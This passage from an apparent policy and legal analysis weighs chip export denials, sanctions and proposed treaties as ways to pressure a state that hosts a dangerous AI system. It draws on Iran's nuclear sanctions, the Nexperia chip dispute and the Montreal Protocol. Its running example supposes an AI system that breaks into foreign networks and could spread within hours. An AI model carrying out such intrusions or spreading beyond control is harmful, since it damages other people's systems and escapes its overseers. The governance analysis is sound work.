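The first is a transactional policy that lets Chinese companies rent American AI computing power through the large American cloud companies. The second is strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, and an end to licences for China to buy Nvidia's H200 chip. In January 2026, BIS stopped refusing licences for some AI chips for China and began deciding case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) limit shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to US customers, and require a laboratory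 to test every shipment. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) adds that recipients must screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips.

| American computing power as a multiple of China's | Transactional policy | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 | 12 |
| 2030, if China's own chip production grows slowly | 5 | 17 |
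| 2030, if it grows quickly | 3 | 5 |

If Chinese chip factories struggle, Chinese firms would have about 6 percent of the American total in 2030 under strict enforcement, compared with 20 percent under the transactional policy. If the factories do well, Chinese firms would have 20 percent even under strict enforcement. The effect of American policy therefore depends heavily on how well those factories do, which the United States does not fully control. Denying China chips also gives it a stronger reason to build the factories, which is the main argument of Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others who want looser controls.

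Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy somewhere between the two, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree. It also argues that neither policy makes sense unless the United States first stops smuggling and unregulated remote access.

The ratios measure who is ahead, but not safety, since a Chinese company with 6 percent of a rapidly growing American total could still run a dangerous system. A smaller host with no chip industry would be much more exposed to a refusal, but it could still try to rent computing power abroad. The responding state would then have to restrict foreign data centres that serve the host's companies, much as the November rule does.

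### Chips that are already installed

Data centres can keep running the chips they already have after the US refuses to license new ones, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has mostly accepted this. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that chips for companies headquartered in embargoed countries still needed a licence wherever the companies operated. But it also said that "bona fide" data centre operators otherwise complying with its rules did not have to stop using or servicing chips because of the guidance, "until further notice". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) observed that BIS had not defined which operators were bona fide.

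The November rule is tougher, but an operator that already has enough chips, or expects to buy from a Chinese supplier, has less reason to fear future export restrictions.

Withholding further chips would be slow to affect a system that is already running. Suppose the responding state promised the host 200,000 chips over four years and has delivered 120,000 when the intrusions begin. The dangerous system runs on 10,000 of them. If a tenth of the host's working chips failed each year and the host always gave the system priority, the system would not run short for more than twenty years. Withholding spare parts and software updates might shorten that, but hardly to months.

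The host would feel the loss of the remaining 80,000 chips much sooner if it wanted to train a larger successor. Denying chips is therefore better suited to slowing the next system than to stopping the present one. Denial also works best before delivery, so a supplier worried about AI should send chips in small batches and make each batch depend on the host's conduct.

### Measure 5: withdrawing the chip-supply commitment

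If the commitment is political, as the American promises to the UAE and Saudi Arabia appear to be, withdrawing it is retorsion. The responding state can stop helping the host obtain chips, end any special exemption and return to deciding each application under its ordinary rules.

Withdrawing the promise does not give the responding state a right to refuse every licence, because the host is a WTO member and its GATT rights do not depend on the promise. A policy of refusing all chips to the host amounts to Measure 2. It is much easier to defend announcing only that the promise has lapsed and then judging the host's applications by the same standards as everyone else's, because the host loses only a privilege that other members never had.

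If the commitment is binding, the responding state should first use any exit clause or security exception. A countermeasure would have to suspend the deliveries, not cancel them, and would depend on the same untested due diligence claim as Measure 3. The host's losses would also grow as more deliveries were missed. Suppose each missing chip would have earned the host's companies $500 a month in profit. After six months, with 25,000 promised chips undelivered, they would be losing $12.5 million a month, slightly less than the $15 million in monthly harm assumed for Measure 3. Once all 80,000 chips were overdue, they would be losing $40 million a month, or 2.7 times the harm, which would be much harder to call proportionate.

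The responding state should make the withdrawal easy to reverse and tell the host what would restore the supply. A host that has built data centres for the withheld chips has a strong reason to negotiate, since the buildings earn nothing while they are empty. But the system would keep running on the chips it already has during negotiations, so the responding state would need other ways to protect its networks.

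## Iran's nuclear programme and the Nexperia chip cut-off: does economic pressure work?

Refusing to supply new AI chips could take years to affect a system that already has enough of them. Economic pressure on Iran over its nuclear programme also took years. But in 2025, a Chinese export ban on cheap components made by the chipmaker Nexperia stopped a car plant in less than a month. A responding state needs to know whether its own measures would work as slowly as the pressure on Iran or as quickly as the Nexperia ban.

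### From UN demands to an oil embargo

Iran is a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids it to make nuclear weapons and requires it to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In June 2003 the agency's head reported that Iran had failed to declare some of its nuclear material and facilities. The ICJ's *1955 Treaty of Amity (Judgment)* (2021), in a case Iran later brought against the United States, recounts what followed. In July 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. In December it required all states to stop supplying goods that could help the programme. Iran kept enriching uranium despite several more resolutions.

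The United States and the EU then went well beyond what the Council required. A US law signed on 31 December 2011 threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they dealt with Iran's central bank. A country could exempt its banks by buying much less Iranian oil, and twenty countries eventually did. On 23 January 2012 the EU, which bought about a fifth of Iran's oil exports, decided to stop buying Iranian oil by 1 July (Congressional Research Service, 2012).

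The EU also barred its insurers from covering Iranian oil cargoes. European companies insured about 95 percent of the world's tankers, so the ban affected Asian buyers too. The US Energy Information Administration's *Iran's oil exports not expected to increase significantly despite recent negotiations* (2013) reports that exports fell below 1 million barrels a day in July 2012. They recovered somewhat in August and September, after Japan, South Korea and India offered government guarantees for the ships and China and India began to accept an Iranian insurer.

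Iran's oil exports averaged 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011, 1.5 million in 2012 and 1.1 million in the first nine months of 2013. Its oil revenue fell from $95 billion in 2011 to at most $69 billion in 2012, according to EIA's *Sanctions reduced Iran's oil exports and revenues in 2012* (2013). Oil provided more than half of the government's income.

Iran is outside the WTO, so the EU could stop buying its oil without breaking the GATT. Freezing the Iranian central bank's assets was legally riskier, because lawyers disagree over whether state immunity protects them. Iran had also broken written obligations and binding UN orders, so its opponents had a much clearer legal complaint than a state could make today about a foreign AI system.

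### What brought Iran to agree?

On 24 November 2013 Iran accepted an interim agreement that stopped its nuclear programme from expanding, in return for modest sanctions relief. On 14 July 2015 it reached a full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the EU. Iran accepted limits on enrichment and closer inspection, and the others agreed to lift nuclear-related sanctions.

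President Obama gave the sanctions most of the credit. In a speech quoted by the online magazine Jadaliyya, he said they had crippled Iran's economy and led voters to elect Hassan Rouhani, a relative moderate, as president in June 2013.

The American government's own researchers had been less sure. In May 2013 *Iran Sanctions* (Katzman, 2013), another report to Congress, found that the economic damage had not yet forced Iran's leaders to compromise and might be fading as Iran adapted. Ten months later the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2014) said that the damage had led them to accept the interim agreement. Between the two reports, Iran's oil exports fell from about 1.25 million to about 1 million barrels a day, which hardly explains the change by itself.

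Iran had elected a new president, but the United States had also changed its offer. At talks in spring 2013, Iran offered to suspend its most advanced enrichment only if the other side recognised its right to enrich and lifted some banking sanctions. Each side rejected the other's proposals, according to MERIP's *Learning from the Past in the Iranian Nuclear Dispute* (2014). Around the same time, the United States signalled in secret talks in Oman that it could accept some enrichment in Iran.

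An account published by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, attributes this concession to Iran's nuclear progress. By January 2013 Iran needed only eight to twelve weeks to produce enough material for a bomb. According to the account, Obama concluded that Iran would have a weapons option before sanctions could force it to give in, leaving him to choose between war and a nuclear-armed Iran.

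The National Interest's *5 Lessons from Getting Iran to the Table* makes a related argument from the timing. Iran agreed to talks nearly two weeks before the EU adopted its embargo, and after the United States and the EU had dropped their demand that it suspend enrichment first. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the American law was already in force and European governments were openly discussing an embargo, so Iran may have been responding to losses it expected.

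Iranian politics also mattered. LSE's *The Iran nuclear deal* (2015) points to splits among conservatives, the size of Rouhani's victory and the domestic reasons that led Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, to support the agreement. Gulf News' *Sanctions didn’t force Iran into talks* argues that sanctions helped the factions that wanted a deal, but that those factions would lose support if Iranians stopped believing the sanctions would ever end.

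The middle position fits the evidence best. Sanctions made an agreement worth more to Iran, and the concession on enrichment gave Iran something it could accept. After 2018 the United States applied more pressure without a comparable offer, and got no agreement.

### Maximum pressure and the disputed return of UN sanctions

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and ordered American sanctions to return within 180 days. In his memorandum, he complained that in 2016 Iran had twice exceeded a limit on heavy water, which some reactors use. However, the IAEA found Iran in full compliance in its quarterly reports from July 2015 to May 2018, according to *The Rise and Fall of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

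Iran's exports of crude oil and condensate peaked at about 2.7 million barrels a day in June 2018, as buyers prepared for the sanctions (EIA, 2018). They fell to almost nothing in 2019. Iran responded by harassing oil tankers, according to Reason's *Why Economic Sanctions Against Iran Are Backfiring*, and began to exceed the nuclear agreement's limits. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Talks with the Biden administration failed in 2022.

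Writers with very different views on Iran policy agree that this "maximum pressure" campaign did not achieve its nuclear aim. According to an essay in Politico (2025) that is sceptical of Obama's diplomacy, the sanctions badly damaged Iran's economy but won no nuclear concession. Bajoghli, Nasr and colleagues, in *How Sanctions Work*, argue against long economic campaigns of this kind and also find little evidence that the United States achieved its aims, according to a review in Phenomenal World (2024). The failure does not prove that strong pressure never works, because the United States had just abandoned one agreement, which gave Iran reason to doubt its next promise of relief.

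Trump combined economic pressure with an open military threat in March 2025. He reportedly gave Khamenei sixty days to make a deal or face serious consequences. Iran first refused to negotiate, then agreed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concludes that the coercion raised tensions but also gave Tehran a reason to talk. The talks did not produce an agreement in time, and in June Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

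Britain, France and Germany could still use snapback, a legal tool from the 2015 agreement. Any participant could tell the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Permanent members, including Britain and France, could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning. The three governments started the process on 28 August 2025, and by their account the sanctions returned a month later.

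Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions returned. They say the legal basis for Council action on Iran's nuclear programme expired on 18 October 2025, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*伊朗感谢俄中两国在召集联合国安理会讨论核计划问题上的立场*, 2026). Russia's UN ambassador has spoken of two parallel realities, one in which snapback happened and one in which it did not. The dispute also kept the Council from filling its committee posts for the first eight months of 2026, according to Massoud (*Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, 2026).

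By then Iran and the United States had fought a war of more than three months. A memorandum signed on 14 June 2026 ended it and allowed 60 days for negotiations. Iran wanted economic relief, but the Council was divided, so it was unclear who could lawfully provide it (Arab News, *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal*, 2026). On 9 September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council for the first time in twenty years, while the UN sanctions committee remained paralysed (Kossaify, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, 2026). In October the United States proposed a separate multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). Iran's security chief still refuses to send the country's enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists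 Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

A snapback clause can get round a veto, but it cannot make a powerful country enforce sanctions that it considers void. A host state backed by a permanent member of the Security Council could probably keep trading with that member. A dispute over whether the sanctions were valid would also make it harder for a WTO member to defend its measures as a Charter obligation under Article XXI, because other members could deny that the obligation existed.

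### Iran's case under the 1955 treaty

In 1955, when Iran was an American ally, the United States and Iran signed a treaty of amity much like the one the United States signed with Nicaragua a year later. The treaty provided for freedom of commerce, limited restrictions on payments, and allowed either country to ban trade with the other only if the ban also applied to all other countries. It survived Iran's 1979 revolution, and Iran sued the United States under it on 16 July 2018.

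In the ICJ's *Traité d'amitié de 1955 (ordonnance 3 X 18)* (2018), the United States argued that the dispute was really about the nuclear agreement, which it called a political arrangement with no binding obligations. The Court answered that one act can fall under several instruments. A responding state that withdraws a political chip-supply commitment under Measure 5 should therefore also check whether the withdrawal would breach its older treaties.

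The treaty exempted measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. As in the Nicaragua case, the Court held that judges could review whether this exception applied. It did not decide whether the exception covered the oil and banking sanctions, but it thought the exception could not plausibly cover sanctions affecting humanitarian goods or the safety of civil aircraft.

In *Alleged Violations of the 1955 Treaty of Amity*, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) unanimously ordered the United States on 3 October 2018 to remove any obstacles its renewed sanctions created to exports of medicines, medical devices, food, farm products, and the parts and services that keep civil aircraft safe. The Court found that Iranians could otherwise suffer irreparable harm before the final judgment. An exemption for medicine is of little use if no bank will transfer the money, and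 the order also required the United States to grant the necessary licences and leave the related payments unrestricted.

US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the same day that the United States was ending the treaty, calling the decision "39 years overdue". Pompeo (2018), in *Secretary of State Mike Pompeo's Remarks to the Media (Excerpts)*, described the order as a defeat for Iran because the Court had refused to block the sanctions more broadly. He said existing humanitarian exemptions would stay. The treaty required a year's notice, so it continued to bind the United States until October 2019. The withdrawal did not stop Iran's case.

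The case has moved slowly since. The Court confirmed its jurisdiction in February 2021, and in September 2023 the United States was still asking for about three more months to prepare its last written pleading (ICJ's *1955 Treaty of Amity (Order 18 IX 23)* (2023)). By May 2025 the Court's docket listed no judgment on the merits (ICJ's *Alleged Violations of the 1955 Treaty of Amity*). The Court did reject the American security defence in a related case about Iranian assets (ICJ (2023)).

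A responding state with a similar treaty should exempt food, medicine and aircraft safety parts from the start and name a bank that can process payments for them. For example, if it suspends the host's landing rights under Measure 3, it should not also cut off safety parts for the host's aircraft.

### Nexperia: cheap chips and thin stocks

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors. Many cost only a few cents, but a modern car can contain hundreds. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, about $4.5 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

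On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government invoked the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law that let it block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. It cited poor governance and a risk to European supplies. The United States had just extended its Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies, and Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, was on that list. In October an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang Xuezheng, who controlled Wingtech, as a director of Nexperia and put nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights under independent administration.

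China retaliated on 4 October by banning exports of certain finished components from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Nexperia made most of its wafers, the silicon discs that contain the chips, in Europe, but sent many to Dongguan in southern China for assembly and testing. The head of its Chinese arm told Yicai Global that about 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments had come from the Dongguan plant (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026).

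Carmakers and their suppliers often had only a few weeks of these chips in stock, and they had to test another company's part before they could use it. Volkswagen warned of possible stoppages. On 28 October, 24 days after the ban, Honda stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, and it also reduced production in the United States and Canada. Trump and China's President Xi met two days later, and China began to exempt some exports in early November. On 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order as a gesture of goodwill.

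The ban thus helped win a concession in 46 days. The meeting between Trump and Xi also contributed, by producing a wider trade truce under which the United States suspended its new rule on subsidiaries. The ban did not restore Wingtech's control of Nexperia, because the court's measures stayed in place when the government suspended its order. A responding state could face the same problem if a host government gave in but needed its courts or a reluctant company to carry out the shutdown.

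Wingtech sued Nexperia in a Dongguan court in May 2026 for 8 billion yuan, and in August it announced that the court had frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and the equipment maker ITEC. Nexperia in turn sought $2 billion from Wingtech and three others, alleging that they had set up a competing supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain in China*). In November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 93 percent lower than a year earlier.

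Nexperia's European management stopped sending wafers to its Dongguan plant in late October 2025. The Chinese arm looked for other suppliers and says it reached mass production on larger, 12-inch wafers in less than 11 months (Zhang (2026), in *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*). The claim comes from a company executive in a Chinese state newspaper, but it is plausible for such simple chips.

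### How long a supply cut can hurt

A supply cut starts to hurt when the target's stock runs out, and it loses much of its force when the target finds a replacement. The carmakers had weeks of stock left but probably needed months to find a replacement, so China could obtain a concession before they changed suppliers. The longer-term drawback for China was that the cut gave them a reason to buy elsewhere.

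Unlike a carmaker, a data centre does not use up its chips, so the host would probably find another supplier long before the dangerous system ran short. To get results within weeks, the responding state would have to withhold something the data centre needs continuously, such as imported electricity, fuel for its generators or specialist maintenance. Cutting off power would also affect homes and hospitals, and would often breach a supply contract or treaty. Maintenance is a better target if only a few foreign companies can do it.

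The responding state should also check its own stocks before it acts. If the host makes most of a component that the responding state's factories need, and those factories have a three-week supply, the host could force them to close by withholding it, long before the chip refusal affected the host's AI system. Stockpiling a year's supply of a cheap component beforehand might help more than restricting another product.

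The law only partly limits retaliation by the host. If the responding state takes a lawful countermeasure, the host may not answer with another countermeasure, because the responding state has committed no wrongful act. But the host can still answer with retorsion, and it can impose an export ban that breaches the GATT if it is willing to defend a WTO case for years. China's ban on exports of Nexperia's chips would be hard to reconcile with Article XI, but a ruling would have come far too late to help Honda.

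### The wider record

Iran and Nexperia are unusual cases, but researchers have also tried to measure how often economic pressure works in general. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) examined 204 sanctions episodes since the First World War. They gave each episode two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sanctioning countries wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted nine or more as a success.

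By this measure 34 percent of the episodes succeeded. The rate was 51 percent when the sanctioning countries wanted a modest policy change, and between 21 and 31 percent for larger aims such as changing a government or stopping a military campaign. A host government that considers an AI system essential to its economy or army may see a request to switch it off as a major demand, even though the request sounds modest.

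A one-point change in a single score can reverse the verdict. An analyst might give the 2015 Iran agreement a 3 for its result, because Iran accepted strict limits but kept enriching uranium, and a 3 for the contribution of sanctions. The product is 9, which counts as a success. Another analyst who thought the American concession mattered more might give the contribution of sanctions a 2, which would lower the product to 6, a failure.

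In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Robert Pape (1997) checked an earlier edition of the data, which counted 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted only five, a success rate below 5 percent. Of the other 35, he argued that force or the threat of force had decided 18, the target had not made the concession in eight, six were not really economic sanctions, and three were unclear.

Pape's objection is strongest where governments used both sanctions and military force, as they did against Iran in 2025. But his standard leaves out cases in which sanctions made a real contribution alongside something else, as Kimberly Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, argued in reply. Governments rarely rely on economic pressure alone, so a responding state would want to know how much such pressure adds to other measures as well as whether it can succeed by itself.

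Both counts also miss many threats that succeeded before anyone imposed sanctions. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Daniel Drezner (2003) found that a significant number of disputes ended at the threat stage, and that targets conceded more in those disputes than when sanctions followed. Clifton Morgan and colleagues later compiled 1,412 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions from 1945 to 2005. Many of their cases are trade disputes, in which a government gives up much less by conceding than it would by abandoning a nuclear programme or a valuable AI system.

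Nicholas Miller (2014) applied similar reasoning to nuclear weapons in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made American sanctions against countries seeking nuclear weapons much more likely. Miller found that sanctions have since failed to stop programmes already under way, but have deterred countries that depended heavily on the United States from starting one. The countries that still went ahead had less to lose from sanctions, so looking only at them makes sanctions seem weaker than they are.

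This pattern is bad news for the responding state in the running example. The host state has already built the system, seen the evidence and refused to act, so it has probably decided that it can bear the likely consequences. The same threat might have worked better before the host approved the data centre, particularly if the host depended on the responding state for chips or security.

### Harm to civilians

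Even sanctions that exempt food and medicine can make both harder to obtain. According to Reason, the Iranian government could not access its money abroad under renewed American sanctions and needed complicated deals to buy food and medicine. Sellers and banks sometimes refuse lawful business because they could lose access to the American market if they make a mistake.

In *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (2025), Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot compared death rates in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. They estimated that unilateral sanctions were associated with about 564,000 deaths a year, similar to the toll of armed conflict. Children under five accounted for about half of these deaths. They found no statistically clear effect for UN sanctions.

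The figure is uncertain, and the study gives a range of about 368,000 to 761,000 deaths a year. Governments also tend to impose sanctions on countries already in political or economic crisis, so some of the deaths might have happened anyway. The study used several statistical methods to separate the effects of sanctions from those of the crisis, but no method can do this perfectly. Even a much lower figure would be a strong reason to avoid a broad embargo.

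Refusing AI chips would probably harm far fewer civilians than cutting a country off from oil revenue and banks. Ending aid might do more harm than refusing chips, although it is the easiest of the five measures to defend legally. If the aid pays for vaccines or clinics, children in a poor host state could suffer because of a data centre decision their parents had no part in. The responding state could keep funding the health programmes and end its support for the host's digital industry.

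### Hours, weeks and years

The table compares how long the main steps in the two cases took.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| China's ban on Nexperia exports | Honda's stoppage in Mexico | 24 days |
| Formal start of UN snapback | Disputed return of the sanctions | 30 days |
| China's ban on Nexperia exports | Suspension of the Dutch order | 46 days |
| Iran's court filing | The ICJ's order on humanitarian goods | 79 days |
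| US banking law of December 2011 | Iran's interim agreement | 23 months |
| US banking law of December 2011 | The 2015 agreement | 3½ years |

An AI emergency could be over before the first of these steps. The Slammer computer worm of January 2003 infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. A large AI system would probably spread more slowly, because it needs big files and powerful chips, but it could still do serious damage in hours. No trade measure can affect a host's economy that quickly. The responding state would have to rely on its own network defences and on persuading the host to disconnect the system.

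The responding state has more time when the harm is repeated but limited, as in the running example, where the intrusions had already continued for six months after the host received the evidence. A supply cut like China's could work in that time if the responding state controlled something the host was about to run out of. Suspending landing rights or raising tariffs would probably take longer, because the host's companies can absorb losses for a while and its government can wait to see whether the pressure lasts.

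Chip restrictions suit a danger that is still a year or more away. Even then, a host could hurry to finish training a new system before it ran short of chips. Iran similarly came closer to being able to make a bomb while sanctions took effect, until the United States had weeks rather than years to respond.

Only a threat could change the host's decision within hours, because it could work before the host suffered any loss. The host would need to know beforehand what it stood to lose, what it had to do and how it could get the measures lifted. The responding state should settle these terms while the host is still deciding whether to build the system, and keep an official on call who can tell the host's government that the conditions have been met.

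## Proposals to use trade and chip restrictions against states that do not control AI

A single government can warn a state of the economic measures it would face for hosting a dangerous AI system, but that state may be able to buy its chips elsewhere. Several researchers have therefore proposed agreements under which many countries would restrict trade in AI chips or AI products with any country that does not control its AI. Such restrictions are legally difficult because a country that never joins the agreement has not broken any promise, and it may still have rights under the WTO and other treaties.

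### Certified countries and chips for members

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would audit governments rather than companies. A government would pass if it had adopted the agreed safety rules and could enforce them. Members would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell that country chips and other things it needs to build AI. GovAI's summary of the scheme, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, describes the import ban as a condition of certification and the export ban as only a possible one.

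The scheme is modeled partly on aviation regulation. The US regulator checks whether other countries meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, and it can bar airlines from operating in the United States if their home country falls short. Another model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and publicly lists countries whose own rules are weak. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, although Trager and colleagues accept that the task force's effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

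A member that kept trading with uncertified countries would lose its own certification. Governments often prefer to let others bear the cost of sanctions, and this rule is meant to solve that problem. But such a strict agreement would be harder to launch, and if one large market left, others might follow.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) relies more directly on chips. It proposes that the United States and its allies, which contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain, offer access to it as a benefit of joining a coalition. Members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits with poorer members, and stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. They could deny outsiders chips, large amounts of cloud computing, and the weights of dangerous models (the numbers that make up a trained system). A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the same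 restrictions.

Neither scheme exists, and the conditions that governments have begun to attach to chip supply are mostly different. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a "diffusion rule" that, according to the Carnegie Endowment, sorted countries into three groups: close allies with almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed countries that already could not buy the chips, and a large group in between. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May and turned to separate deals and licences. Such deals can attract unlikely partners. Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). The American conditions, like the rule of November 2026, mainly concern diversion to China rather than AI safety.

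### The 2025 draft agreement

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition against building AI much smarter than people. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, slightly less than some leading models needed in 2025, and put all but the smallest clusters of AI chips under inspection.

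Under Article VI, sales of AI chips between members would normally go ahead, while sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial. The rules for chipmaking equipment are stricter, because chips are useful for only a few years but a factory can keep producing them. Even a member would need the consensus of the coalition's Executive Council to buy it. Members would also need authorisation to sell non-AI advanced chips to non-members. Non-members could still rent AI chips inside member countries, under monitoring, though Scher and colleagues suggest members could end this too.

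Article XI covers disputes between members. A member accused of breaking the rules must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the member to give up hardware or call for sanctions.

Article XII also covers non-members. It applies when there is credible evidence that a state or company is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement's limits, or is about to start. Except in emergencies, members should try measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans before anything harsher. The draft doesn't specify which trade they should restrict or for how long. Members would promise not to retaliate against the harsher steps, but that promise does not clearly cover the economic measures.

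A member could leave on twelve months' notice but would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a similar agreement and recommends only four months' notice, so that members can resume development before an outsider overtakes them. Four months is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. The shorter period would also give other members less time to change a departing member's mind, and most economic pressure takes longer than four months to work.

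Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

### When the target never joined

A treaty does not bind a state without its consent. If the host state in the running example had joined none of these agreements, its refusal to follow their rules would not be a wrongful act and would not justify countermeasures. Other states would need to show that it had broken some other obligation, such as due diligence. The agreements also would not release their members from obligations they already owed the host under earlier treaties.

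| Proposal | Who is cut off, and why | Main economic measure | Legal position if the target is a WTO member that never joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Any country without a certificate | Ban on goods made with its AI, possibly also on chip sales | Needs a WTO exception |
| O'Keefe | Countries that stay outside or break the safety rules | Export controls on chips, cloud computing and model weights | The chip controls need a WTO exception |
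| Scher and colleagues, Article VI | All non-members | Presumption against selling them chips and chipmaking equipment | Needs a WTO exception |
| Scher and colleagues, Article XII | Anyone credibly suspected of work towards superintelligence | Trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans | Trade restrictions need an exception, and visa bans are usually retorsion |

As with Measure 2, refusing to sell to a target state outside the WTO is normally retorsion. Whether asset restrictions are lawful depends on who owns the assets, because freezing a foreign investor's property could breach an investment treaty.

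The legal situation would be very different if the host had joined the draft agreement, because letting a company exceed the training limit would then breach a written commitment. The International Law Commission treats a breach as injuring every party when it radically changes the position of all of them, as secret rearmament would under a disarmament treaty. By the same reasoning, any member could probably take countermeasures over a forbidden training run without waiting for damage.

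But the draft might not cover the system in the running example, which breaks into networks, because a company could have trained it legally below the limit or before the agreement began. Trager and colleagues' scheme fits the example better, because their audit would examine whether the government can enforce safety rules on its companies. A host that admits the intrusions and declines to stop them should fail that audit.

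### The ozone treaty's ban on trade with outsiders

The best precedent for cutting off outsiders is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. The amended *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, required members to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. Members also had to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, and those that did not object to the list had to ban imports of the products from non-members.

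The original version put pressure on exporters through its caps on consumption. The Protocol defined a member's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. Every ton that a French company sold to a non-member would have used up part of France's allowance. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), the purpose was to make exporting countries persuade their customers to join.

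States could also avoid the ban without joining. Under paragraph 8 of Article 4, members may trade with a non-member if they determine that it fully complies with the Protocol's controls and has supplied the data to show it.

By 1997 the Protocol had 163 parties, and every UN member state has since joined. The trade ban helped, but the OECD describes it as one part of a package that also gave developing countries money, technical help and ten extra years to comply. China and India joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund for developing countries. CFCs were also fairly easy to replace. DuPont, the major American producer, announced in October 1986 that substitutes could be on sale in volume within five years if the incentives were right. There is no similar substitute for advanced AI for a government that expects it to decide the country's economic or military future.

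### Would the GATT allow an AI version?

The Montreal Protocol's negotiators also asked whether the GATT would allow restrictions on CFC trade with non-parties. In UNEP's *Report of the Sub-Group on Trade Issues* (1987), they provisionally concluded that Article XX(b), the exception for protecting life and health, would allow members to treat non-parties differently as long as this was not arbitrary or unjustifiable. Several experts thought that exempting non-parties that followed the rules would avoid discrimination altogether. No government ever challenged the ban at the GATT or the WTO, so no panel has confirmed these views.

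Trager and colleagues think an AI version would probably be lawful too. A panel would weigh how important the aim is, how much the measure helps, how far it restricts trade, and whether a milder one would work. They expect AI controls to pass if the controls reduce the risk and follow international standards. They also rely on the GATT's security exception but do not discuss the emergency in international relations that panels now require.

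A ban on selling AI chips to outsiders has a reasonable chance under Article XX(b). The defence need not fail because experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. In a 2001 asbestos case, the WTO's Appellate Body said a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. In a 2007 case on retreaded tyres, the Appellate Body also accepted that a measure can contribute to health as part of a wider policy whose results take years to appear.

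The presumption against selling chips to outsiders is harder to defend, because a panel would ask why members could not use a milder measure, such as selling the chips on condition that inspectors monitor them. Letting outsiders rent monitored chips helps the defence somewhat, because it reduces the loss of trade. Restrictions on non-AI chips would be the hardest to justify, since most of those chips would go into phones and other ordinary products.

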